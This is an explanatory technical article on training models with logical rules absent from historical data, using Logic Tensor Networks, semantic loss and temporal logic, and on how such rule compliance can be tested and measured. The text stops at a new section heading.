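# Training models with domain knowledge to follow rules absent from historical data, and how this is tested

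## What it means for a rule to be absent from the data

A machine learning model trained on past records learns what people did, which may differ from what a rule requires. Suppose a hospital trains a model on several years of patient histories to predict whether staff will schedule an operation next. De Santis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring*, give the example of a new rule that lets staff plan surgery only if the patient went home more than a week ago. If many patients in the old records got a surgery date two or three days after discharge, the model will have learned that pattern, and nothing in its data would lead it to drop the pattern when the rule takes effect.

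A rule is absent from the data if it did not exist when staff made the training records, or if the records seldom or never comply with it, which can be true of old rules too. In the loan applications of a Dutch bank, one of the four sets of records that De Santis and colleagues used, only 13.09% of the training cases complied with the rules under study. Developers also can't easily avoid the problem by planning ahead. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) calls it unrealistic to expect that they know every requirement at the start, or that the requirements then stay fixed.

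The usual remedy is to give the model domain knowledge, meaning information about the task that does not come from the training examples, such as an expert's rule, a statute, or a written specification. Researchers call this knowledge injection. It is hard to establish whether this makes a model follow absent rules, largely because of difficulties with the tests.

### Rules and compliance

A rule states which outputs it allows or requires for which inputs. $Y$ is the set of all possible outputs, and $A(x)$ is the subset that the rule allows on input $x$. A model $f$ complies on $x$ if $f(x) \in A(x)$. For the hospital, $Y$ contains "schedule" and "do not schedule". If the patient went home within the past week, $A(x)$ contains only "do not schedule". For everyone else, the rule does not apply, so $A(x) = Y$. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022),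 a survey of the field, uses much the same definition: a set of logical formulas that limit the outputs each data point can meaningfully have. Some formulas depend on the input, as the hospital's rule does. Others only relate outputs to each other, such as a requirement that any image labelled "shark" also be labelled "fish".

The compliance rate is the share of applicable rules that the model's outputs satisfy. Only applicable rules count because, in logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. A patient who went home a year ago therefore satisfies the seven-day rule whatever the model predicts. If such patients counted, a model could break the rule at every opportunity and still look compliant. A similar problem can arise during training when A is something the network itself predicts, such as "this patient is at high risk". The network can then satisfy the rule by predicting that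 A is false instead of making B true. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) proposes a training loss designed to avoid this.

### Taught, supplied and unstated rules

How much a good score proves depends on when the model got the rule, if it ever did.

A taught rule reaches the model during training. The hospital builds the seven-day rule into the training procedure, which adjusts the model's weights, and then tests whether the model applies the rule to new patients even though the old records conflict with it. A supplied rule reaches the model only at test time, alongside the case. Researchers call such a test zero-shot if the model gets no further training on the new rule. An unstated rule never reaches the model, so the model can comply only by accident or by inferring the rule from something else, perhaps a broader principle it learned.

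Success with one kind of rule is not evidence of success with the others. A model that has learned a seven-day wait in its weights may have no way to take in a ten-day wait, and if the hospital moves to ten days, the earlier training will cause errors. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) similarly argues that how much explicit rules in general help outside the training distribution depends on whether the encoded knowledge is still valid there. A language model that follows a rule in its prompt may return to its earlier behaviour once the rule is removed. A model that does well on an unstated rule may do so only because its training data already favoured that rule.

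### How knowledge gets into a model

*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) sorts methods by whether knowledge enters through the training data, the architecture, the learning algorithm, or a check on the finished model's outputs. A slightly different division is more useful for rules absent from the data.

The easiest method is to compute a feature from the rule and add it to the model's inputs. The hospital could add a yes/no feature, "went home within the past week", to every record. This makes the relevant patients easy to identify, but the model still learns what the feature means from the old outcomes, and when the rule is absent from the data, those outcomes lead it to the wrong conclusion.

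A second method changes the training objective by adding a penalty for breaking the rule. Von Rueden and colleagues write the general form as

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \Big( \lambda_l \sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda_r R(f) + \lambda_k L_k(f(x_i), x_i) \Big)$$

where $L$ measures disagreement with the recorded outcomes $y_i$, $R$ discourages needlessly complicated models, $L_k$ measures violation of the prior knowledge, and the $\lambda$s set the weight of each term. Since $L_k$ does not use $y_i$, developers can compute it on cases that have no recorded outcome. On cases with a recorded outcome, an absent rule sets the first term against the last. Suppose every old record under the seven-day rule has the outcome "schedule", and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to that outcome. With the standard log loss and a penalty proportional to $p$, training minimises $-\log p + \lambda p$.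 For $\lambda \le 1$ the best value is $p = 1$, so the penalty changes nothing. Above that the minimum lies at $p = 1/\lambda$. A weight of 2 gives an even chance of breaking the rule, and a weight of 10 still leaves a probability of one in ten. Nor does a low penalty on the training cases guarantee compliance on any other case, as *DeepSaDe* (2023) notes. Logic Tensor Networks, which train a network to make logical formulas true to a degree between 0 and 1, belong to this family.

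Developers can also build the rule into the network's structure. KBANN, a 1989 system described by Giunchiglia and colleagues, turns the facts in a set of rules into input neurons, the intermediate conclusions into hidden neurons and the final conclusions into output neurons. Ordinary training then refines the weights, but often corrupts the original rules. Later designs add a fixed layer on top of the network that corrects its outputs, which guarantees compliance for the kinds of rules the layer can handle. A cruder method, masking, sets the probability of every forbidden output to zero. Because the layer and the mask both guarantee compliance, a compliance rate of 100% gives no information about what the network learned.

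With language models, developers can use a looser method and put the knowledge in the training text. This text can be a statute, a manual, or a model spec, which is a document that describes how the model should behave. Von Rueden and colleagues observed in 2019 that knowledge is easier to integrate when it is represented more formally. Training text is less formal, but it covers rules that nobody has managed to write as formulas. It doesn't guarantee that the model will follow those rules, and developers can only find out how it affects behaviour by testing the model.

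The last method is to make the rule an input. The model is trained on many rules, each paired with a case it governs, and learns to apply whatever rule it is given. A language model given the instruction "answer in at most five sentences" in its prompt works this way. A tester can supply a new rule without retraining only if the model is of this kind, so tests of supplied rules nearly always use one.

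### Rules about the order of events

Many rules in hospitals, banks and software concern sequences of events. An event log records many runs of a process, such as patients' hospital stays. The ordered events of one run form a trace, and the first few events of a trace form a prefix. While a run is still under way, a predictor has only the prefix as input. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about traces. *Time to Reason* (2026) explains that LTL was designed for sequences that never end, so work on business processes uses a variant for finite ones. Most of the rules researchers write in it need only three operators.

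*Always*, written $G$, requires a condition to hold at every step. The hospital's rule becomes $G(\text{recent} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{schedule})$, which means staff never schedule surgery for a patient who went home recently. Plain LTL can express the order of events but not the time between them, so separate code has to determine from the dates whether "recent" is true.

*Eventually*, written $F$, requires something to hold now or at some later step. The formula $F(\text{check-up})$ requires at least one check-up before the trace ends. Combining $G$ and $F$ gives rules about responses. For a language model that uses software tools, *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses $G(\text{search} \rightarrow F\,\text{cite})$ to require that every search is eventually followed by a citation.

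*Until*, written $U$, requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another becomes true. The formula $\neg\,\text{pain relief}\ U\ \text{check-up}$ forbids pain relief before the post-operative check-up. Definitions differ on traces where the check-up never happens. Under the "strong" reading in *Time to Reason*, such a trace breaks the rule, while under the "weak" reading in *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning* (2025), a trace with neither event satisfies it. De Santis and colleagues add "or pain relief never happens" to their version of this example, so a trace without pain relief satisfies their rule under either reading.

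The operator also affects when a rule can be checked. An "always" rule is broken as soon as one operation happens too early. With an "eventually" rule, a missing event might still occur until the run ends, so Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only on finished traces.

### What different tests can show

Suppose the hospital tests its old model on 1,000 cases, 40 of which concern patients who went home within the past week. Under its old practice, the hospital would have given all 40 a surgery date, and the model predicts one for each. It makes no mistakes on the other 960. If the answer key follows the new rule, the model's accuracy is 96% and its compliance rate is 0. If the answer key comes from the old records, its accuracy is 100%, and a second model that differs only in following the rule gets 96%. Testing against the old records therefore ranks the model that breaks the rule above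 the one that follows it.

The compliance rate alone can also mislead. A model that never schedules anybody complies on all 40 cases, but if 600 of the other 960 patients rightly had operations, its overall accuracy is 40%. Reports need to give both numbers, and should also give accuracy on the cases outside the rule.

The most direct way to make an absent rule noticeably affect test results is to add cases it governs to the test set. De Santis and colleagues add compliant cases to a random sample. The measured accuracy, however, then depends on the mix. If the 40 cases above are combined with 40 of the others, the old model's accuracy falls from 96% to 50%, although the model is the same. In compliant cases from old records, people happened to do what the rule requires, so a model can get some of them right by copying people. These cases can't be used to test what the model does when the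 rule conflicts with past practice.

When models take rules as input, testers can train them on some types of rule and test them on others. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, keep 58 output rules for testing, separate from the 29 new ones they wrote for training. A good result is evidence that the model can use rules it did not practise, but the evidence is weaker if the types are similar, as a limit on words is similar to a limit on sentences. Elkoussy and Perez kept two kinds of workflow out of training and, in another test, gave the tools in familiar workflows unfamiliar names. The renaming test can rule out that the model memorised names, but it does not show whether the model can follow an unfamiliar procedure.

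Holding out combinations of rules is an easier test, because every rule appears in training, though never in the same combination. Gangloff and Hůla (2026) measured the difference in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*. They trained small networks on 6×6 puzzles similar to Sudoku, each with two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. One version of the network got a symbolic description of the active rules, another got two solved puzzles that obeyed them, and a third got no rule information. The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which every cell was correct.

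| What was new in the test | Rule description | Two solved examples | No rule information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combination of trained rules | 98.5 | 95.4 | 65.4 |
| Pairing of trained rules never active together before | 67.6 | 82.3 | 63.1 |
| New rule, every pair of its components seen together | 79.0 | 90.8 | 56.7 |
| New rule, some pair of its components never seen together | 34.6 | 65.0 | 52.1 |

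"Components" are the pieces of a rule's description. For example, a rule that row 6 equals row 1 shifted by three combines a type of link, a direction, a position and a number. The network with the description was nearly perfect on new combinations. On the hardest new rules, though, a correct description lowered its score by 17.5 points compared with no description. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that the network had come to rely on the description because every training puzzle included one, so it never had to infer rules from the grid. Blanking out the description for half of the training samples raised the score on those rules from 34.6% to 58.8%, which fits their account. They tried only one small architecture, so the percentages may not carry over to large language models. The gap between the table's first and last rows is still a good reason not to treat success on new combinations as success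 on new rules.

A tester can also keep the rule and hold out a range of values. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, examine a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained to learn small invented languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others are instructions such as "repeat the previous disc three times". Every instruction in training produced between two and eight discs, so "repeat nine times" could not occur. The network struggled with rules even slightly out of distribution, that is, systematically different from its training data. The hospital equivalent would be to train with waiting periods of 3 to 14 days and test with 21. If the model failed, that would suggest it treats "14 days" as a familiar label and not as a quantity. The test would not measure how well the model follows other kinds of rules,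 even if it passed.

Sometimes nobody knows the right answers under a new rule, because it is too recent for anyone to have applied it. Testers can then edit the rule and compare the model's outputs before and after, which computer scientists call a metamorphic test. *LawShift*, by Han, Yang and colleagues, applies this test to statutes. If the hospital's wait changes from seven days to ten, the model should stop scheduling a patient who went home nine days ago, but its answer for a patient who went home a month ago should stay the same. The test needs both kinds of patient, because a model that ignores the rule passes every comparison in which nothing should change. Testers also learn little from the comparison about whether the original prediction was correct.

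The test closest to real use splits the data by date at an actual change of rule, training on cases from before the change and testing on cases from after it. Both the rule and the cases are real, but other things change along with the rule. A hospital, for example, may see different patients, hire staff, or record things differently, and any of these could cause a drop in accuracy. The later records again show what people did, including people who had not yet heard of the rule or who ignored it. A language model's training text may also have contained the new rule, in which case the tester wrongly assumes that the model was never taught it. A real change also provides only one rule to test, or at most a few.

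### Three controls

None of these designs shows by itself that the injected knowledge produced the result. For that, the score needs something to stand beside.

The obvious control is the same model with the same architecture and training data but without the knowledge, which provides a baseline. In the puzzle experiment, the network given rule information scored 34.6%, while the network without it scored 52.1%, so the information clearly hurt performance. Without the control, 34.6% would have looked like a weak but real ability. The baseline also varies with the test. The uninformed network solved 65.4% of the puzzles with new combinations, because the filled-in cells of a puzzle reveal a good deal about its rules.

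Practitioners will want to see rule training compared with hard enforcement, which is ordinary code that blocks or corrects outputs that break a rule, whatever the model has learned. In the hospital example, one line of code can overrule "schedule" if the patient went home within the past week. With that line added, the old model has a compliance rate of 100% and does just as well as before on the other 960 cases. Training therefore has to offer some other advantage, such as handling cases where the code cannot tell whether the rule applies. Enforcement is less certain to help in tasks with many steps. Elkoussy and Perez used the same formulas to score seven language models and to block their forbidden tool calls. Blocking a call with a warning, but allowing it if the model tried it again, improved compliance for five of the seven. A stricter version that ended the run after repeated violations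 was the worst setting for four of the seven, since a model cannot recover from a mistake once its run is over.

The third control, a false rule of the same form, tests whether a method's gains come from the content of the rule. Extra knowledge can make a model more robust whatever its content, because it adds terms to the loss or noise to the inputs. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with language models of that period, which received facts from a database to help them process a text. On a task of finding medical terms, the model without added facts had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.5. Facts that matched the text raised it to 94.0, facts picked at random to 93.9, and random noise to 93.8. Across 12 datasets, matching facts did no better overall than random ones. The study used facts rather than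 rules, and the models are old, but the same control applies directly to rules. A tester could teach one copy of the hospital model the real rule, and another copy that surgery may be planned only *within* a week of discharge. If the method conveys content, the second copy should follow the false rule and do worse on the real one. If both copies improve by the same amount, the content of the rule did not matter.

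### Why the number of rules matters

Suppose a researcher teaches a model six rules, as many as De Santis and colleagues wrote for each of their event logs, tests each rule on 1,000 cases, and finds an overall compliance rate of 80%. The 6,000 cases are not independent, because a model that has failed to learn a rule will tend to fail on all 1,000 cases under it. The standard error is therefore larger than the roughly half a percentage point that independent cases would give.

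Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as $1 + \rho(n - 1)$, where $n$ is the number of cases per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between cases in the same group. If each rule is a group and $\rho$ is a modest 0.1, the design effect is 100.9. The 6,000 cases then carry as much information as 59 independent ones, and the standard error grows to about 5 percentage points. Doubling the number of cases per rule raises the effective number only from 59 to 60, while doubling the number of rules raises it to 119.

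Corrections of this size occur in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages tripled once the calculation allowed for questions sharing a passage. With only six groups, the correction itself becomes unreliable. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, both the usual error bars and those corrected for groups were too narrow on small tests. For simple pass rates they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better with few observations. If the Wilson interval is applied to rules instead of cases, a model that has learned six rules out of six has a 95% interval of 61% to 100% for its success rate on similar rules.

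Even that calculation assumes that the six rules are a random sample of the rules that matter, but in practice researchers pick rules that are easy to write down and check. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, show how much a convenient choice can mislead. They asked GPT-4 to count a word in lists of 20, with 500 trials per condition. It was right 48.2% of the time when the lists contained "mango" and "peach", and 29.6% of the time with "airedale" and "aspidistra". Rewording the question about mangoes raised its accuracy to 76.2%. Each figure is precise for its own condition, but none measures how well GPT-4 counts in general. Generating rules by program is a partial solution, and *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) does this for logical rules of adjustable difficulty. This method can produce as many rules as needed,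 but they come from the generator rather than from a real setting such as a hospital.

How much of this applies depends on the claim. A hospital that has taught its model the seven-day rule, and only wants to know whether the model follows it, can test that one rule and should collect as many cases under it as possible. If a researcher claims that a method teaches rules in general, each rule counts as one observation, so 6,000 cases under six rules amount to six observations of varying quality.

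## Training a process outcome predictor with logical rules

De Santis and colleagues inject rules mainly by changing the training objective. Their model predicts how an ongoing case will end from its first few events. They use four public event logs. In two of them, BPIC2012 and its larger successor BPIC2017, the cases are loan applications and the outcome is whether the bank accepts them. In a log of traffic fines, the outcome is whether the driver pays in full or the authority sends the fine to credit collection. In the smallest log, which covers hospital patients with sepsis, the outcome is whether the patient is admitted to intensive care. A second paper from the same group, also from March 2026, uses the same logs and finds that rules can ruin the predictor unless developers control the rules' influence during training.

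### From event log to formulas

The method first cuts every trace into prefixes and labels each prefix with the outcome of its whole trace. De Santis and colleagues explain the remaining steps using the example of a hospital that wants to predict complications after surgery. The network outputs $P(l)$, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the patient with prefix $l$ is to have complications.

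Code then computes features from each prefix. Some record which activities have taken place and in what order. Others record durations, such as the hours between surgery and the first antibiotics. The rest come from data attached to the case, such as age or a test result. The model can use a test result only once the test has taken place, since nobody would have the result before then.

The rules refer to these features, and many of the rules come from the same logs. Process mining software searches for regularities in the order of events, such as "a check-up immediately follows surgery". Rules about time come from analysing how well past cases kept to agreed time limits. For rules about patient data, the software looks for correlations with the outcome, such as complications being more common when oxygen saturation falls below 90%. Experts also add rules by hand, for example that diabetes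 raises the risk of complications.

An expert's rule or a new regulation can be absent from the data. Mining software, however, derives a rule from patterns in the log, so an ordinary network could in principle learn the same pattern from the same records. Injecting a mined rule directs the network to one of many patterns, which can help a lot when the log is small, but it doesn't test whether the network can follow a rule that the records contradict. The software must also mine only the training cases, or the rules will carry information about the test cases into training. The method accepts both mined rules and rules from experts or regulations, and a single score for all six rules of a log cannot show which kind produced a gain.

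The next step translates the rules into first-order logic, which can make statements about all members of a group. One rule about antibiotics becomes

$$\forall l\,\big((\text{WaitTime}(l, \text{surgery}, \text{antibiotics}) > 2 \;\wedge\; \text{Age}(l) > 60) \rightarrow P(l)\big)$$

In words, every patient over 60 who waits more than two hours for antibiotics after surgery will have complications.

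The translation can change what a rule means. An expert would say that prompt antibiotics make complications less likely, but under the formula, a patient who gets them within two hours will have no complications. De Santis and colleagues apply that formula to the patients who did have complications, so it contradicts the recorded outcome of every patient it covers. They also translate the LTL rule "every history review is eventually followed by an examination" into a formula that requires both a review and an examination after it, so a trace without a review satisfies the LTL rule but not the translation.

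The antibiotics rule also differs from the seven-day rule about scheduling surgery because it is a claim about what happens to patients. If reliable records contradict it, the rule is wrong, and a model that learns to follow it will predict worse. The seven-day rule prescribes what staff may do, so new records should match it once it takes effect.

### How a Logic Tensor Network learns from formulas

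In ordinary logic a formula is either true or false. This is of little use for gradient-based training, because a small change in the weights usually leaves every truth value unchanged. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets truth values range from 0 to 1. A predicate, meaning a statement about a case such as "this patient will have complications", becomes a function that returns a truth value. The function can be plain code, as for $\text{Age}(l) > 60$, which always returns exactly 0 or 1, or a neural network, as for $P$. De Santis and colleagues use two types of sequence-processing network for $P$, an LSTM and a Transformer.

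Arithmetic replaces the logical connectives. For truth values $a$ and $b$, the operators that Badreddine and colleagues recommend are $1 - a$ for "not $a$", $ab$ for "$a$ and $b$", and $1 - a + ab$ for "$a$ implies $b$". For "every", they combine the truth values of the individual cases with an operator called pMeanError. If $d_i$ is the distance of case $i$ from full truth, meaning 1 minus its truth value, the combined value for $n$ cases is

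$$\text{pMeanError} = 1 - \left(\frac{d_1^p + d_2^p + \dots + d_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1$$

Suppose a rule has truth values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for three patients, so the distances from full truth are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. With $p = 1$ the operator is a plain average and gives 0.70. With $p = 2$ the mean of the squared distances is 0.17 and its square root is about 0.41. Subtracting this from 1 gives about 0.59. As $p$ grows, the result approaches 0.3, the lowest value. During training, a small improvement counts the same for every patient with $p = 1$, but with $p = 2$ it counts seven times as much for the patient at 0.3 as for either of the others. Badreddine and colleagues generally train with $p = 2$, because concentrating on outliers makes optimisation difficult, but in one example they use $p = 5$ to check after training whether a rule holds.

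Recorded outcomes enter training as formulas too. One states that $P$ is true for every prefix in the positive set, and the other that $P$ is false for every prefix in the negative set. The knowledge base $\mathcal{K}$ contains these two data formulas and the injected rules. A further pMeanError, called SatAgg, combines the truth values of all the formulas, and training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

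$$L = 1 - \text{SatAgg}_{\phi \in \mathcal{K}}\,\mathcal{G}_\theta(\phi)$$

where $\mathcal{G}_\theta(\phi)$ is the truth value of formula $\phi$ under the current weights. Each formula counts once, however many cases it covers, so 100 positive cases together matter as much as 900 negative ones.

The loss can also keep falling after the predictions are all correct. If the network gives every positive case 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, each one is classified correctly, but the formula about them is still only 0.7 true.

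When a rule is absent from the historical data, it matters a great deal how its formula treats cases the rule doesn't cover. Suppose the hospital with the seven-day rule has a log of 1,000 patients, 40 of whom went home within the past week, and the model is certain to schedule all 40. If the rule is written as an implication over all patients, it is fully true for the other 960. Its overall truth value is then 0.96 with $p = 1$ and 0.80 with $p = 2$, although the model breaks it for all 40 patients it covers. Badreddine and colleagues also define a guarded quantifier, which covers only the cases that meet a condition. Applied to just those 40 patients, the rule has a truth value of 0.

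The guard can determine whether the prediction follows the rule or the records. Suppose that 640 of the 1,000 patients got a surgery date, including all 40 under the rule, and that each formula is a plain average and all formulas have equal weight. The data formula then contributes 1/640 per patient towards "schedule". The unguarded rule contributes only 1/1000 per patient in the other direction, so the network still predicts "schedule" for the patients under the rule. The guarded rule contributes 1/40 per patient, so the network follows the rule instead. The antibiotics formula above has no guard.

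De Santis and colleagues train on batches of 32 prefixes, so a rule that covers 4% of cases will have no applicable case in about a quarter of the batches. In those batches, the formula counts as true and does not affect the weights.

### Three ways to inject a rule

De Santis and colleagues inject rules at three points. The first is feature expansion, the extra yes/no input described earlier. In the antibiotics example, this input records whether a patient is over 60 and waited more than two hours.

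Output refinement puts the whole formula, including $P(l)$, into the knowledge base. For a 70-year-old who waited three hours, the condition has truth value 1, so the implication $1 - a + ab$ reduces to $P(l)$, and training raises the predicted risk. For a 40-year-old, the condition has truth value 0, so the implication is 1 whatever the network predicts, and the rule has no effect. Of the three methods, only this one directly trains the prediction to agree with the rule.

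Parallel constraints are rules that don't mention the outcome, such as "antibiotics follow surgery". Their truth values go into SatAgg along with everything else. De Santis and colleagues leave out prefixes that violate these rules to avoid misleading the predictor.

The parallel rules seem unable to teach the predictor much in these experiments. The design allows a separate network for each rule, but the experiments used fixed functions of the prefix, which have no trainable weights. Each rule's truth value therefore enters SatAgg as a constant. In the derivative of pMeanError, a constant only multiplies the gradients of all the other formulas by a common factor, and Adam, the optimiser used here, largely cancels such factors. This may explain why parallel rules improved the scores only slightly in De Santis and colleagues' comparison of the injection points, where output refinement helped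 most.

### Semantic loss, the rival method

As a baseline, De Santis and colleagues trained the same two types of network with semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived from probability instead of graded truth. For a rule $\alpha$ and a network that gives probability $q_i$ to each yes/no output $X_i$, it is

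$$L^s(\alpha, q) \propto -\log \sum_{x \models \alpha} \;\prod_{i:\,x \models X_i} q_i \prod_{i:\,x \models \neg X_i} (1 - q_i)$$

The sum runs over every combination of outputs $x$ that satisfies the rule. Each product is the probability of drawing that combination if every output is sampled independently from the network's predictions. The loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability that such a sample satisfies the rule. Developers multiply this loss by a weight $w$ and add it to the ordinary loss.

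Suppose a network gives an image a probability of 0.8 for "shark" and 0.6 for "fish", and the rule is that every shark is a fish. Only "shark but not fish" breaks the rule, and its probability is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.68, and the loss is $-\log 0.68$, or about 0.39. The implication operator of Logic Tensor Networks also gives the rule a truth value of 0.68.

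The methods differ on more complicated formulas. Xu and colleagues prove that logically equivalent rules always have the same semantic loss. Logic Tensor Networks don't guarantee this. With the operators above, a statement with truth value 0.9 drops to 0.81 when it is written as "A and A". However, computing semantic loss for an arbitrary rule can be very slow.

Xu and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with a simple rule, that each image shows exactly one digit. With only 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, the rule raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With labels for the full training set, it made almost no difference (99.34% without the rule and 99.36% with it). This is evidence that rules can make up for scarce labels, but the rule never conflicted with a label, so the experiment didn't test rules that contradict the records.

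For output refinement, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks both give patients who meet the antibiotics rule's condition an extra outcome label taken from the rule. The patient's data determine whether the condition holds, and $P(l)$ is the only output involved. When the condition holds, semantic loss is $-\log P(l)$, the ordinary log loss for a patient whose recorded outcome is "complications". When it doesn't hold, the loss is zero. Logic Tensor Networks likewise penalise only the distance between $P(l)$ and 1 for patients under the rule. The two methods differ in how heavily they penalise a mismatch with the label.

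If the label from the rule conflicts with the record, the prediction falls between the two. For a patient without recorded complications, minimising $-\log(1 - P) - w \log P$ gives $P = w/(1 + w)$, so a weight of 1 gives a prediction of 50% and a weight of 9 gives 90%. An even simpler baseline would be to rewrite the outcomes of all cases under a rule to match it and then train an ordinary network. De Santis and colleagues did not include that baseline, so their comparison does not show how much of the logical machinery is needed for rules of this form.

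### Satisfying every rule with a useless predictor

The group's second paper tests giving rules the same weight in the knowledge base as the recorded outcomes. On the sepsis log, the LSTM version had an F1 score of 18.8 and an accuracy of 21.4%, so reversing every prediction would have raised its accuracy to about 79%.

A model that predicts the rarer outcome for almost every patient would produce numbers like these. If 21% of patients are positive and the model calls everyone positive, its accuracy is 21% and its F1 score averaged over the two outcomes is about 18. Such a model also has a 100% compliance rate on rules of the form "if this condition holds, the outcome is positive", even if testers count only the cases to which a rule applies.

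The paper calls this vacuous satisfaction, a term that in logic normally means an implication is true because its condition is false. Networks do learn to satisfy rules by making the condition false. The derivative of the rule's truth value, $1 - a + ab$, with respect to the condition $a$ is $b - 1$, which is never positive, so making the condition less true never lowers the rule's truth value. According to *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), if a network's predictions for both parts of a rule are usually near 0, most of the gradient acts to make the condition less true.

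He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, show the effect with objects that have a shape and a colour. They gave a network labels for the shapes only, plus the rule that blue objects are circles. The network predicted colours correctly at first, but after training it no longer predicted blue for any object. Most of the objects were neither blue nor circular, and training on each of them made the network slightly less likely to predict blue.

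In a similar test on handwritten digits, Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, removed the labels from all images of the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The Logic Tensor Network avoided seeing a 9 in 99.6% of the rotated images, which satisfies the rule because its condition is not met, but it recognised only 7.8% of the 6s. With semantic loss, the corresponding figures were 100% and 0%. The Logic Tensor Network's accuracy over all digits was 60.5%, against 88.4% for a network trained without the rule. Two other methods did learn the digit from the same rule. DeepStochLog, an earlier system, recognised 97.7% of the 6s, and Takemura and Inoue's own method recognised 92.3%, though these figures fell to 56.6% and 42.4% on a second collection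 of handwriting. The rule therefore contained enough information to learn from, and the results depended on how each method turned it into a training signal.

A network can't satisfy the antibiotics rule by making its condition false, because code computes the patient's age and waiting time, and training can change only the prediction. The sepsis model instead fails by making the conclusion true for everyone. Remedies for false conditions don't necessarily help with that. One version of He and colleagues' remedy leaves cases with a low rule loss out of the average. Cases outside the antibiotics rule already have no influence on $P$, so dropping them would only give more weight to the patients under the rule and push the predictions up more strongly.

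Equal weights could lead to this result. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients had complications and 850 did not, and every formula is again a plain average. For a patient without complications, the data formula pushes $P$ down with a weight of 1/850, while each unguarded rule that covers the patient pushes $P$ up with a weight of 1/1000. Two such rules together therefore outweigh the record. Predicting complications for everyone is still not the best solution, because only the record affects patients outside all the rules, and a network that separated them from the covered patients could predict their outcomes correctly. But the same network weights produce the predictions for all patients, and raising the output for everyone is an easy way to satisfy six rules and one of the two data formulas at once.

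If all the rules require the same prediction, a model can satisfy them by always making that prediction. This doesn't work if some rules require a positive prediction and others a negative one, as with the rules for late and prompt antibiotics.

### Weighting and pruning the rules

The group's remedy trains the network in two stages. In the first, the data formulas get a weight of 0.8 and the rules a weight of 0.2, so the network learns mainly from the records. If these weights multiply each formula in the calculation above, overriding a patient's record would take five rules instead of two. The method then calculates a gating score for each rule from how its satisfaction changes during this stage. It prunes the rules that score badly and keeps those that are consistent and contribute to learning. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, the network continues training with the remaining rules.

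The test used a temporal split, with earlier cases for training and later ones for testing. The table gives F1 scores for a Logic Tensor Network with no rules, with all rules at full weight, and with the two-stage method.

| Event log | Network | No rules | All rules, full weight | Two-stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis | LSTM | 69.1 | 18.8 | 75.8 |
| Sepsis | Transformer | 66.8 | 19.2 | 75.6 |
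| BPIC2012 | LSTM | 53.2 | 45.0 | 57.3 |
| BPIC2012 | Transformer | 55.4 | 33.8 | 62.1 |
| BPIC2017 | LSTM | 69.7 | 66.3 | 70.7 |
| BPIC2017 | Transformer | 70.7 | 66.1 | 72.2 |
| Traffic fines | LSTM | 67.3 | 46.4 | 68.2 |
| Traffic fines | Transformer | 67.3 | 41.8 | 67.7 |

In all eight comparisons, rules at full weight lowered the score, while the two-stage method raised it above that of the version without rules. The gains are between 4 and 9 points on Sepsis and BPIC2012 but at most 1.5 points on the other two logs. The group attributes this difference to the amount of data, since rules add less when the records already show the pattern. The Sepsis gains are less certain than they look, because the scores without rules have standard deviations of 4 to 5 points.

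Part of the gain makes up for a weakness of the Logic Tensor Network itself. On the sepsis log, the two-stage Transformer scored 8.8 points above the version without rules, but only 1.8 points above an ordinary Transformer trained with the standard loss. For the LSTM the advantage over the ordinary network was larger, at 5.2 points. (The paper's text at one point gives 70.59 as the two-stage LSTM's score, where the table has 75.82. The lower figure appears to be that of the ordinary LSTM.)

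The comparison also doesn't isolate what repaired the predictor, because the two-stage method differs from full-weight rules in the weights, the set of rules and the training schedule. A version with weights but no pruning would show whether pruning is needed, and a two-stage version with false rules would show whether the content of the rules matters.

The temporal split has a more basic limitation as a test of absent rules, because the outcomes used for scoring still reflect past practice. The later cases come from the same organisations, and the group did not place the split at a change of rule. The higher scores therefore suggest that the surviving rules mostly agree with the records, as mined rules would. To test compliance more directly, both papers also use a test set with extra compliant cases, and the reported gains are mostly larger there.

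Pruning may even remove rules that are absent from the old records. In the first stage the network mainly fits those records, so a rule that contradicts them will tend to stay unsatisfied. A wrong rule will also tend to stay unsatisfied, and a score based on satisfaction can't distinguish the two. A hospital that must introduce the seven-day rule would need to exempt it from pruning, then find a weight high enough to override the old records without pushing the predictions for everyone else in the same direction.

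## The compliance-aware test set and what its scores show

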